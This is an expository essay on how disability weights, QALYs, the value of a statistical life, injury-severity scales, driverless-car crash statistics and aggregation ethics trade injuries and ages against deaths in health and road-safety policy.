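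Answers like these only rank the conditions, so the researchers inferred the differences in severity from how often people disagreed. If respondents split evenly between two conditions, the model gives both the same severity. If 69% pick the first as healthier, the gap is half a unit, and if 84% do, it is a full unit. The method assumes that people agree more when the difference is larger, but they can also agree when it is small. Almost everyone would say that a person with a broken finger is healthier than someone who also has a small bruise. Comparing each condition with many others reduces this problem.

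The units still aren't tied to death, because none of the comparisons includes a dead person. To tie them to it, the researchers asked some of the web respondents to compare two health programmes. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, give the wording they used when they repeated the survey in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. One programme saved 1,000 people from an illness that kills quickly. The other saved between 1,500 and 10,000 people from a lifelong illness that doesn't kill. Respondents said which programme had produced the greater health benefit. If a respondent judges the programmes equally good when the second saves 5,000 people, the implied weight for the lifelong illness is 1,000 divided by 5,000, or 0.2.

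This question largely failed in the European survey. When the number of people saved from lifelong illness rose from 1,500 to 10,000, the share choosing that programme rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 among the most educated. Haagsma and colleagues think many people answered at random. In *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015) therefore pooled the new comparisons with the old ones but took the link to death from the 2010 web survey alone. They acknowledge that this link rests on a small number of responses.

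Respondents to that web survey were self-selected, and 93% of them had higher education. The household interviewers never asked the question about deaths, so nobody knows whether villagers in Bangladesh would trade death against disability in the same way. Later studies have reused the same link between disability and death. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (2024), for example, collected new comparisons from Dutch adults but used the GBD 2013 weights to fix their position relative to death. The measure has to compare deaths with lasting impairments, but the evidence for that comparison is weak, and much weaker than the total of 60,000 respondents suggests.

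### States worse than dead

Some people say they would rather be dead than live in certain states of health, so QALY quality scores can fall below 0. In a common version of the time trade-off, respondents compare ten years in full health followed by ten years in the bad state with a shorter life entirely in full health. If a respondent finds 6 healthy years as good as the twenty-year life, then 10 + 10q = 6, and the state's quality score q is −0.4. In the EQ-5D values that British researchers drew up in the 1990s, the worst possible state scores −0.594. A treatment that kept someone alive in that state for two more years would lose about 1.2 QALYs, so a program that maximised QALYs would count the extra survival as a harm.

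DALY weights cannot exceed 1, the value for death, because of how the measure is designed, whatever respondents may think. To rate an illness as worse than death in the programme question, a respondent would have to prefer saving fewer than 1,000 people from the illness to saving 1,000 people from death, but the smallest group offered was 1,500. The statistical model then converts every result with a formula whose output always lies between 0 and 1.

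Both rules have drawbacks. Negative scores reflect what people say about their own lives, but those people are mostly healthy and imagining the state, and a patient living in it may disagree. The ceiling prevents such a patient's death from being counted as an improvement, but it also hides the views of anyone who thinks some suffering is worse than death.

### How far do published weights differ?

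In their 2014 review, Haagsma and colleagues found that weights for similar conditions often differed by a factor of two or more, especially for mild ones. The table lists the weights for two severe conditions from several of the studies they compared, plus GBD 2013.

| Set of weights | Who judged | Blindness | Paraplegia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBD 1996 | 10 health experts | 0.60 | 0.725 |
| Netherlands, 1997 | 38 medical experts | 0.43 | 0.57 |
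| Burkina Faso, 2002 | Health professionals | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Burkina Faso, 2002 | Local people | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Estonia, 2009 | 25 medical experts | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| GBD 2010 | Public, 30,230 people | 0.195 | 0.047 treated, 0.440 untreated |
| GBD 2013 | Public, 60,890 people | 0.187 | 0.296 treated, 0.623 untreated |

About 1.7 years of blindness equal one year lost to death at the 1996 weight, compared with 5.3 years at the 2013 weight. The weights for other conditions rose between 1996 and 2010, with untreated epilepsy going from 0.15 to 0.42. The ranking of conditions also differs between sets of weights. Across 12 conditions, the correlation between the Dutch and GBD 2010 rankings was only 0.11, where 1 means identical rankings. The reviewers had to merge stages of disease rather crudely to make that comparison, so the true agreement may be better.

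The weight for blindness fell by two-thirds between 1996 and 2010. The panel, the method and the question all changed over that period, so nobody can completely separate their effects. The switch from experts to the public is probably not the whole explanation, because local people and health professionals in Burkina Faso gave blindness almost the same weight. Salomon and colleagues tentatively suggest that the change in the question may explain the fall. The 1996 study didn't clearly separate health from well-being, whereas respondents in 2010 judged who was healthier, and a blind person can be in excellent health in the ordinary sense of the word. Vision researchers were not satisfied, and in *Does blindness count?* (2017), Braithwaite, Taylor and colleagues asked whether being blind is 17% or 60% as bad as being dead, and why there is such disagreement.

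The wording of the descriptions can affect the weights as much as the question does. In GBD 2010, the description of a spinal cord injury left out incontinence. Once researchers added it, the weight for a treated injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 when the description mentioned difficulty communicating and relating to other people. In the town with two deaths and ten spinal injuries, the older weight would have given the injuries 14 DALYs instead of 89, and the deaths would have made up most of the total.

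Other results from 2010 were odd. Losing both arms, with treatment, had a weight of 0.044, while losing one arm had a weight of 0.130. With new descriptions in 2013, losing both arms had the higher weight. Dependence on heroin and similar drugs had a weight of 0.64 in 2010, more than three times that of blindness. Salomon and colleagues suspect that some respondents expressed moral disapproval because the description, unlike most, named drug use as the cause.

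The published margins of error don't capture any of this. For blindness, GBD 2013 gives a range of 0.124 to 0.260, which reflects uncertainty in the survey data. Every earlier expert weight in the table falls outside that range. Knol, Petersen and colleagues (2009) class the use of such weights as partly a "normative uncertainty" in *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment*, meaning that people fundamentally disagree about how severe an illness is.

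The same survey method did pass one important test. Both formulas multiply a weight by time, so they need weights that don't depend on how long a condition lasts. Salomon and colleagues told some respondents that the conditions would last a week and others that they would last a lifetime, and the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.98. People evidently compare conditions in much the same way over both periods. The test doesn't establish that they consider ten years of pain exactly ten times as bad as one year.

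In 2020, von der Lippe and colleagues reported that the GBD was still using weights from these surveys of the public. The GBD also has to estimate what share of cases are mild or severe, and it applied the same shares to every country, based mostly on American and Australian surveys. If half of all back pain is mild (0.020) and half severe (0.272), the average weight is 0.146, but if four-fifths is mild, the average is 0.070. Local surveys can correct shares that are wrong for a country, and Germany, Scotland and South Korea have worked out their own.

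### Do the weights measure health or judge it?

The GBD researchers say that a disability weight measures how much health a person has lost, not how well the person's life is going. Salomon and colleagues give the example of an illness that causes the same loss of health in two countries but reduces welfare less in the one with disability insurance. They expected judgments about health to vary less between cultures than judgments about welfare, and the results seemed to support this. Each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75.

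Erik Nord, a Norwegian health economist, objected in 2013 that the meaning of the weights was unclear and that the study overstated international agreement. The study's design supports his second objection. The correlations show that people in different countries rank conditions in a similar order, with similar gaps between them, but they can't show agreement about how any condition compares with death, because the household surveys included no questions about that.

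In *Health, well-being, and measuring the burden of disease*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012) questions whether anyone can measure an amount of health. He compares states of health to baskets of goods. A basket with six apples and two loaves is neither larger nor smaller than one with two apples and five loaves, although a shopper can say which is better. Similarly, there is no fact about whether a deaf person has more health than a person with chronic back pain. People can only judge which state is worse, so the weights express the value of states of health.

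This seems right for most of the comparisons that matter. Some have a factual answer, such as mild against severe hearing loss, because a person with mild loss can do everything a person with severe loss can, and more. But people planning health budgets or safety programs seldom need help with those. They need to compare paralysis with brain injury, or either with death, and these comparisons require respondents to decide what matters.

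The philosopher John Broome argues that if the weights express value, they shouldn't cover only health. Asthma is less bad for someone with good housing, and blindness is less bad for someone with internet access, so no condition has a fixed value. Broome would instead measure the total effect of disease on people's well-being.

Hausman accepts that the harm of a condition depends on circumstances but rejects measuring health by its effect on well-being. Many people with paraplegia adapt and live excellent lives. Paraplegia still limits what they can do, but a measure of well-being would have to treat it as a small loss or deny that their lives are going well. Health officials would also need to forecast economic growth, technology and much else to predict anyone's future well-being.

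Hausman's alternative is to average over circumstances:

V = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Here each v is the value of the condition in one setting, and each f is the share of people with the condition who live in that setting. Suppose the right weight for paraplegia were 0.2 in cities with ramps and lifts and 0.5 elsewhere, and 60% of people with paraplegia lived in such cities. The average weight would be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32, which is wrong for people in both settings but may be good enough for a global total. Researchers could instead value the condition in one standard setting, if they can justify the choice. Hausman calls either approach a compromise, and concedes that collecting all the separate values is not feasible.

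Schroeder distinguishes between a measure and its use. On this view, a minister can accept that a blind person has lost 0.187 of full health and still spend far more on preventing blindness than that figure implies. But a minister who funds whatever averts the most DALYs has decided that preventing a year of blindness matters less than a fifth as much as preventing the loss of a year of life.

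## How are injuries traded against deaths in road and vehicle safety?

The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) trades injuries against deaths by giving each a price. It starts from the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount it assigns to preventing one expected death. USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. Economists estimate what people would pay from surveys and from the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs.

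### Six fractions

*Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (Trottenberg and Rivkin, 2011) sets out the fractions of the value of a statistical life (VSL) that the US Department of Transportation assigns to injuries. Because research cannot produce a credible estimate of what people would pay to avoid each possible injury, the department took the fractions from a study by Rebecca Spicer and Ted Miller, which estimated the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) that victims lose. Each fraction is the share of remaining quality-adjusted life that an injury of a given grade on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) typically takes away.

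The department values preventing a grade 3 (serious) injury at 10.5% of the value of a statistical life (VSL). The exchange rate is therefore 1/0.105, or about 9.5 serious injuries per death.

| AIS grade | Fraction of a VSL | Injuries equal to one death | Value at a VSL of $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 0.003 | 333 | $42,600 |
| 2, moderate | 0.047 | 21 | $667,400 |
| 3, serious | 0.105 | 9.5 | $1,491,000 |
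| 4, severe | 0.266 | 3.8 | $3,777,200 |
| 5, critical | 0.593 | 1.7 | $8,420,600 |
| 6, unsurvivable | 1 | 1 | $14,200,000 |

Raising the VSL makes safety worth more relative to money, but the exchange rates between injuries change only when the fractions do. On the department's 1993 scale, a serious injury counted as 0.0575 of a death, so about 17 serious injuries equalled one death. The 2011 revision nearly halved the number of serious injuries needed to equal a death. It also tripled the value of a moderate injury and cut that of a critical injury from 0.7625 to 0.593 of a death.

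The VSL itself is uncertain. When the department raised it to $5.8 million in 2008, it required extra calculations at $3.2 million and $8.4 million, and reminded officials of the figure's "essentially subjective quality". The fractions also assume that the value of preventing an injury is proportional to the health it takes away. Even if a serious injury does take away 10.5% of someone's remaining healthy life, people might be willing to pay far more or less to prevent it than 10.5% of what they would pay to prevent a death.

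Giving every injury of the same grade the same fraction also hides lasting harm. In the Swedish impairment tables, 1,000 grade 1 neck injuries leave about 167 people with a permanent impairment, while 1,000 grade 1 abdominal injuries leave none. Under USDOT's fractions, each group counts as three deaths. Even if all the value of the neck injuries were assigned to those 167 people, each case would count as about a fifty-sixth of a death. That may be too low for someone with decades of neck pain, and it makes a better head restraint look like a poor investment.

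### From the police report to the price

Police officers at a crash can't grade injuries on the AIS, so they use a five-letter scale called KABCO: K for killed, A for an incapacitating injury, B for a non-incapacitating injury, C for a possible injury and O for no injury. To put a dollar value on injuries recorded this way, analysts need to know how many injuries with each letter fall into each AIS grade. Wang (2023), in *KABCO-to-MAIS Translators*, calculated this for the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), using crashes where investigators had recorded both codes.

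The table gives the results for people the police coded A. The last two columns cover crashes in which no car needed towing. The bottom row is the sum of the shares, each multiplied by its fraction of a VSL.

| Actual outcome for people coded A | Everyone | Belted car occupants | Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injury | 6% | 34% | 2% |
| MAIS 1 | 31% | 33% | 17% |
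| MAIS 2 | 30% | 23% | 30% |
| MAIS 3 | 25% | 9% | 41% |
| MAIS 4 or 5 | 7% | 1% | 9% |
| Death | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Average fraction of a VSL | 0.077 | 0.024 | 0.111 |

Only a third of the injuries that police call incapacitating ("A" injuries) reach MAIS3+, the European cut-off for a serious injury. By these figures, an A injury to a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is about 4.6 times as bad as one to a belted occupant. Using the overall average of 0.077 for every A injury therefore undervalues a safer pedestrian crossing by about 30% and triples the value of protecting belted occupants.

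The two group columns are rough because Wang had to scale them using crash data from 1982 to 1986, the last time NHTSA sampled crashes of every kind in such detail. Changing the translator from A injuries to MAIS levels can also change the weight of an injury relative to a death, even when the six fractions stay the same. The previous translator put 55% of A injuries at MAIS 1, compared with 31% in the new one. This change raised the average A injury from 0.052 to 0.077 of a death, an increase of almost half.

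USDOT (2024) assigns a value to each police injury code, in 2023 dollars: $118,000 for C, $246,900 for B, $1,254,700 for A (incapacitating injury) and $13.2 million for K (death). At these values, 10.5 incapacitating injuries equal one death, while Wang's shares and the six fractions give 13. US states don't have to use either figure. According to the Federal Highway Administration's guide *Crash Costs for Highway Safety Analysis* (2022), each state selects and modifies its own crash costs, so a broken leg can be valued differently in neighbouring states.

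The federal truck-safety agency, FMCSA, adds medical bills, lost work and legal costs to the fractions. Its *Crash Cost Methodology* puts the average cost of a truck or bus crash at $330,946 for one with injuries and $15.2 million for a fatal one, so a fatal crash counts as much as about 46 injury crashes. That ratio is much higher than the one for incapacitating injuries because most injury crashes involve only minor harm.

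### What the prices decide

These values help determine which roads and railways get federal money. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) covers a freight and highway grant programme that requires large projects to be cost-effective. Its worked example is a $50 million project that separates a road from a railway at a crossing where seven people died in ten years. At the 2024 VSL of $13.7 million, preventing 0.7 deaths a year is worth $9.59 million. Sparing 1,000 cars a day a two-minute wait adds $403,155. Over ten years, after discounting at 7%, the benefits are 1.4 times the costs, so the project qualifies.

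If the crossing had instead left seven people with grade 3 injuries, the yearly safety benefit would drop to about $1 million and the ratio to 0.2, so the project would fail. To break even, it would need a record of about 47 such injuries in ten years. If many of those were leg injuries, the Swedish tables suggest that more than half would cause lasting impairment, but the calculation uses the same fraction whether or not an injury is lasting.

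### Severity classes in car electronics

Carmakers use a cruder trade-off when they design brakes, steering and other electronic systems. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety, requires engineers to consider what happens if a system malfunctions, for example, if a car brakes hard for no reason on a motorway. They rate the possible harm from S0 to S3. An annex gives AIS thresholds as a guide to these ratings.

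| Class | Meaning | Guide threshold |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | No injuries | At most a 10% chance of AIS 1 or above |
| S1 | Light or moderate injuries | More than a 10% chance of AIS 1 or above |
| S2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | More than a 10% chance of AIS 3 or above |
| S3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | More than a 10% chance of AIS 5 or above |

Engineers also rate how often the driving situation arises, up to E4, and how hard it is for people to avoid the harm, up to C3. The three ratings determine the safety integrity level, from A to D (the strictest). In the standard's table, ratings that add up to 7 give level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management. In a common situation that drivers can't control (E4 and C3), an S1 hazard requires level B, S2 requires C and S3 requires D. The level D target for random hardware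 failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours of operation, ten times stricter than the target for B or C.

Because the thresholds depend on AIS, a survivable injury gets a low rating however long its effects last. A malfunction that gave every driver whiplash would never rise above S1, even if some of them had permanent symptoms. The classes also don't depend on how far a probability exceeds 10%. Under USDOT's fractions, a fault that is certain to cause a grade 4 injury has an expected harm of 0.266, while one that has an 11% chance of causing a grade 5 injury and otherwise hurts nobody has an expected harm of 0.065. The first fault is about four times worse, but ISO 26262 puts it in S2 and the second in S3.

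This design lets engineers agree on a class without estimating exact probabilities, and it prevents anyone from arguing a potentially lethal steering fault down to a lower class by averaging it with harmless outcomes. The standard also assesses harm to each person at risk, including pedestrians, without adding it up across people. No number of strained necks can therefore turn S1 into S3, which is a value judgment about whether small harms can outweigh large ones.

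### What driverless fleets count

Since June 2025, Waymo's public safety page has focused on three outcomes, which Waymo (2025) calls the most severe: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a serious injury or worse. The latest figures go up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
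| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Each outcome has weaknesses. Injury counts depend on someone reporting the injury, and about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human benchmark to allow for them. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone reports an injury or the car has passengers, but they seldom deploy when a car hits a pedestrian. "Serious injury or worse" means that police coded someone A or K, and by Wang's figures most A injuries are less severe than MAIS3+.

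All three outcomes are counted by crash rather than by person. A crash that injures five people counts once, because the federal crash reports that Waymo uses give only the worst injury. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match the way police count vehicles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 recent driverless crashes, describes an SUV that tried to pass a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the pickup reported back pain and declined to go to hospital. If neither vehicle touched the Waymo, the comparison would exclude their injuries.

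The type of crash matters for lasting harm. Waymo cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 against an expected 169). Rear-end crashes, a common cause of whiplash, make up about half of the fleet's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the benchmark. Permanent impairment may therefore have fallen by less than either headline figure, although nobody has measured it.

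Insurance claims could capture some of the injuries that police miss, because a person whose neck starts to hurt two days after a crash can still make a claim. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million driverless miles than for human drivers. However, a payout isn't a medical rating of the injury.

### Why deaths are hard to compare

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically reliable comparison. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the lawyer William Widen put human driving at about one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the UK.

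At the US death rate, 271.3 million miles would produce 3.7 deaths on average. A fleet with the same death rate would still have about a 12% chance of one death or none over that distance. A fleet would need to drive about 222 million miles with no deaths, or 351 million with one, to show with 95% confidence that it is safer than the US average.

The national average is also the wrong comparison for a fleet that mostly drives on city streets, and splitting the data by city leaves even fewer crashes to compare. In Atlanta, according to Waymo (2026), human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and Waymo had none. A fleet no better than human drivers would have about a 30% chance of having none.

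These calculations assume that fatal crashes happen independently. Koopman and Widen point out that a whole fleet runs the same software, so a faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could cause many severe crashes at once. A good safety record wouldn't rule this out.

Combining deaths with serious injuries gives analysts enough cases to study. Waymo explains that if they counted only non-fatal serious injuries, a system that killed people instead of injuring them would look safe. But the combined count doesn't show whether deaths have replaced injuries either. Three deaths in separate crashes add three crashes to the total, as do three incapacitating injuries in separate crashes, although USDOT prices the deaths at $39.6 million and the injuries at $3.8 million.

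### Who bears the remaining harm

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that all US cars become autonomous overnight and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. In this scenario, every remaining victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman expects the public would reject this outcome, with good reason, even though it saves 30,000 lives a year.

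The example raises several objections at once, since the victims are children and the cars are breaking the law. Koopman and Widen also quote a simpler case from the transport researcher Noah Goodall, in which an autonomous vehicle kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Goodall suggests that this may be unacceptable despite the net saving of 900 lives, partly because the occupants chose the car and benefit from the ride, while the pedestrians bear extra risk for no benefit. A 2020 expert report for the European Commission similarly recommended that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls.

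Koopman would set several minimum requirements rather than adjust the weights, because a large enough benefit to passengers could outweigh a pedestrian's death even if that death counted double. The requirements include a total risk no higher than that of human drivers, no substantial extra risk for any identifiable group, and compliance with traffic laws. A vehicle that failed any of them would be unacceptable, however well it did on the others.

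Koopman plays down a drawback of this approach. Blocking Goodall's vehicle would mean 900 more deaths, and those people have families too. Somebody also has to decide which groups count. If analysts tested 20 groups whose risk hadn't changed, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one that seemed worse off. Choosing a short list of groups before the data come in would avoid most of that problem.

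Waymo's figures don't show a shift of this kind. Crashes with injuries were 93% lower than the benchmark for pedestrians, 86% lower for cyclists and 82% lower for motorcyclists. The figures count injuries of any severity, so they might not show a change in how badly pedestrians get hurt. They also don't separate out children or wheelchair users.

### One death against a few lasting injuries

People who give death a special status usually point out that it ends all of a person's plans and that nobody can compensate the victim. A survivor can adapt, and many people with severe impairments say that their lives are good. But an injury at 25 can last for 50 years, and the worst brain injuries take away much of what death does. People also accept some risk of dying to avoid disability, for example when they choose dangerous surgery over losing a limb.

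USDOT's fractions are a middle position. Two critical injuries count as 1.19 deaths, so preventing both takes priority over preventing one death. The highest fraction is 1, so no injury can count as worse than death, even though some people rate certain health states as worse. Many philosophers who reject simply adding up harms would still consider the number of people harmed when the harms are this close in seriousness. They disagree much more about minor injuries.

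### Can minor injuries add up to a death?

Under full aggregation, enough small harms always outweigh a large one. The department's prices work this way for delays as well as injuries. It values travel time at $21.80 an hour and a death at $13.7 million, so 628,000 hours of delay, or about 19 million two-minute waits at a railway crossing, count as much as one death.

The philosopher Alastair Norcross argues that we already accept this, though it sounds monstrous to many people. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), he observes that a lower national speed limit would save lives but inconvenience a great many drivers, and that few people think a government must impose one. People make a similar choice for themselves when they accept a tiny risk of dying to drive across town for something trivial.

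Another argument for full aggregation uses small steps. By USDOT's fractions, one death equals 1.7 critical injuries, one critical injury equals 2.2 severe ones, one severe injury equals 2.5 serious ones, one serious injury equals 2.2 moderate ones, and one moderate injury equals 15.7 minor ones. Multiplying the unrounded ratios makes one death equal to 333 minor injuries. Anyone who thinks no number of minor injuries can outweigh a death has to reject one of these steps, whatever its ratio, or deny that the steps can be combined.

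T. M. Scanlon's best-known counterexample, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), concerns Jones, a worker trapped under equipment in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Most people think the station should stop the broadcast however many are watching. Adding up the viewers' disappointment seems to miss that no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's.

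Limited aggregation is meant to respect both intuitions. Frances Kamm argued in *Morality, Mortality* (1993) that if we can save only one of two people, the chance to cure a third person's sore throat as well shouldn't decide which one we save. Alex Voorhoeve developed the idea in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). On this view, we add up only the claims that are serious enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. By Voorhoeve's test, a smaller harm is serious enough if someone could permissibly avoid it themselves instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. Losing one's legs passes this test when the larger harm is death, but a headache does not.

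Suppose serious injuries are relevant to a death and minor ones aren't. One safety measure prevents a death, and another prevents five serious and 300 minor injuries. Under full aggregation, the second measure is better because it scores 5 × 0.105 + 300 × 0.003 = 1.425, compared with 1 for the first. Under limited aggregation, the minor injuries don't count, so the second measure scores only 0.525 and preventing the death is better.

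The rule can produce circular rankings. It ranks preventing ten serious injuries (1.05) above preventing one death and, if minor injuries are relevant to serious ones, preventing 400 minor injuries (1.2) above preventing the ten serious ones. But it also ranks preventing the death above preventing any number of minor injuries. No set of scores can put the three options in that order, so a program that picks the highest total can't follow the rule. Some defenders reply that the strongest claim among all the available options should determine what is relevant, so adding an option can change the choice between the others. That removes the circularity but makes the software's behaviour harder to predict and test.

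Risk makes the problem harder, because a road agency hardly ever chooses between a known victim and a crowd. A higher speed limit might give each of a million people a one-in-a-million extra chance of dying. On one view, each person's claim against the higher limit rests only on that tiny chance, so it is no stronger than a claim to avoid a bruise, and the small benefits of faster travel can outweigh it. On another view, the relevant claim belongs to the person who will eventually die, and no convenience could justify the higher limit, or perhaps most driving. The first view seems more reasonable for risks spread evenly over people who also share the benefits. It is much less convincing where the same pedestrians bear the risk every day and other people get the benefit.

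Sweden's Vision Zero, which parliament adopted in 1997, rejects the trade. Claes Tingvall, one of its architects, and Narelle Haworth argued in *Vision Zero* (1999) that nobody may exchange life and health for other benefits such as mobility. Designers therefore start from what a human body can survive. The suggested limit is 30 km/h where cars and pedestrians mix and 70 km/h where cars might collide head-on. The policy tolerates crashes that cause only slight injuries, so a roundabout that replaces a few deadly collisions with many minor ones counts as a success.

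Vision Zero aims to eliminate both deaths and serious injuries, which no budget can do at once, and it doesn't set out what an agency should do first. The Norwegian economist Rune Elvik warned in *Can Injury Prevention Efforts Go Too Far?* (1999) that unlimited spending on preventing road deaths could take money from other ways of saving lives and raise deaths overall. If an agency refuses to state an exchange rate between injuries and deaths, anyone can still work one out later from what it built.

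In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern propose a formal definition of harm for AI systems, based on whether an action causes someone to be worse off than a default level. They show that adding up each person's expected harm, the obvious way to extend the definition to a whole society, can give unacceptable answers. They also discuss alternatives that weight probabilities and individual harms differently.

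Squaring each of USDOT's fractions before adding them gives large harms more weight, so that one death equals 111,000 minor injuries instead of 333. But it also raises the number of serious injuries equal to one death from 9.5 to 91, which would badly undervalue the lasting harm that many of them cause. A designer could instead cap the total for minor injuries so that it never reaches one death, but once the total neared the cap, further minor injuries would add almost nothing to the harm the program counts.

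## Is the death of a young person a greater harm than that of an old one?

USDOT assigns the same dollar value to every prevented death, so the death of an 80-year-old counts as much as the death of a 30-year-old. If harm is instead measured in life-years lost, and the 30-year-old would have lived another 50 years and the 80-year-old another 10, the younger person's death counts as five times as bad. A program that minimised lost life-years would then accept up to a 5% risk of death for the older person to avoid a 1% risk for the younger one. Every measure that includes deaths involves a judgment about age, because ignoring age means giving every age the same weight.

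### A year at 25 and a year at 70

The first DALYs did more than count years. They also multiplied each year by a weight that depended on the person's age, x, in that year:

weight = 0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x)

Here e is about 2.718. Multiplying by x makes the weight rise through childhood, and the exponential term later reduces it. At age 5 the weight is 0.1658 × 5 × 0.819 = 0.68. It peaks at 1.52 at age 25 and falls to 0.71 by age 70, so a year at 25 counted more than twice as much as a year at 5 or 70.

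Researchers chose the figure of 0.1658 rather than measuring it. Larson (2013), in *Calculating disability-adjusted-life-years lost (DALYs) in discrete-time*, explains that they picked it so that the world's DALY total for 1990 would be the same with and without age weights. The weights therefore shifted harm between ages without changing that total.

Researchers also discounted future years at 3%. At that rate, as Knol and colleagues note, a healthy year gained ten years from now counts 26% less than one gained today. A year that lies 50 years ahead counts 77% less. For a death that costs L years of life, the discounted loss is

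(1 − e^(−0.03L)) / 0.03

which turns 50 lost years into 25.9 and 10 lost years into 8.6. The table applies each rule to the two deaths.

| What the measure counts | Death at 30 | Death at 80 | Deaths at 80 equal to one at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, or one VSL for everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Life-years | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Life-years, discounted at 3% | 25.9 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| Life-years with age weights | 50.9 | 4.7 | 10.8 |
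| Life-years with both (the original DALY) | 29.6 | 4.1 | 7.2 |

Age weights double the advantage of the young, while discounting shrinks it, because most of a young person's lost years lie far in the future. At 7%, a rate US agencies also use, one death at 30 counts as much as only 1.9 deaths at 80. An analyst who never mentions age can therefore change how the deaths of young and old people compare by choosing a discount rate.

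Age weighting and discounting can change DALY totals substantially. For one group of sleeping-sickness patients in Zambia, *Estimating the economic and social consequences for patients* gives 285 DALYs with neither adjustment, 336 with age weights alone, and 221.5 with both.

### Why the GBD dropped both

The designers of the age weights defended them on the grounds that young and middle-aged adults look after children and the old, so other people suffer when these adults fall ill. In *Disability-Adjusted Life Years* (1997), the economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson called the implications of age weighting and discounting unacceptable. They also complained that supporters of the DALY had treated measuring the burden of disease and allocating resources as one task, although the two need different information.

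Their complaint seems right about the age weights. If a year at 25 counts for more because other people depend on 25-year-olds, the total no longer measures how much health the patients have lost. The same reasoning would make a nurse's year count for more than an unemployed neighbour's, which nobody proposed. Polinder and colleagues add that the weights lacked an empirical foundation. *Burden of disease in Thailand* kept the 3% discount rate but rejected the age weights because "children and older people should not be valued less than adults".

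Discounting has a better defence, at least for spending decisions. Suppose a health ministry can invest its budget at 3% and values a healthy year equally whenever it comes. It can always buy 3% more health by waiting another year, so it never treats anyone. Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin described this problem in 1983, and it is one reason why cost-effectiveness studies usually still discount health. But the argument is about when to spend money. It gives no reason to think that a year at 79 is worth less to the person living it, or to discount health in a table of the world's diseases, which doesn't involve deciding when to spend a budget.

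The GBD dropped both adjustments starting with its 2010 edition. Anand and Reddy (2019), in *The Construction of the DALY*, think Anand and Hanson's criticism led to this change. Larkins, Bruce and colleagues (2022), in *A scoping review of burden of disease studies estimating disability-adjusted life years*, describe it as an attempt to simplify the results.

### Years lost compared with what?

A plain count of life-years still depends on age and on how long researchers assume the dead person would otherwise have lived. Anand and Reddy mention that every death could be measured against the longest recorded life, 122 years. A death at 30 then means a loss of 92 years and a death at 80 a loss of 42, so the younger death counts as only 2.2 times as bad. Some older studies used a fixed cut-off at 75, which makes the losses 45 years and zero, so no number of deaths at 80 could equal one at 30.

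The GBD's life table has changed too. The 1990 study assumed a life expectancy at birth of 82.5 years for women and 80 for men. The 2010 study used 86 for both, based on the lowest death rate at each age in any country with more than five million people. The GBD researchers justified the shared table by arguing that society has no reason to aim for less health for men. Anand and Reddy object that women live longer partly for biological reasons, so a woman who dies at 60 loses more years than a man who dies at the same age. In their view, a shared table understates the burden of disease on women relative to men.

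Anand and Reddy use the table to forecast the years a person would have had, while the GBD uses it as a target that everyone deserves to reach. The same difference affects whether to use a separate table for each country. To choose between treatments in Mozambique, Anand and Reddy would use Mozambique's own death rates, because a patient saved there still faces them. But if researchers used national tables to compare countries, a child's death in Mozambique would count as a smaller loss than one in Japan, the kind of result that Larkins and colleagues call unethical.

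### The rest of a life

The argument for counting life-years is that death harms people by taking away their future, so it harms them more when they lose more years. Few people would hesitate to save a 20-year-old over a 95-year-old.

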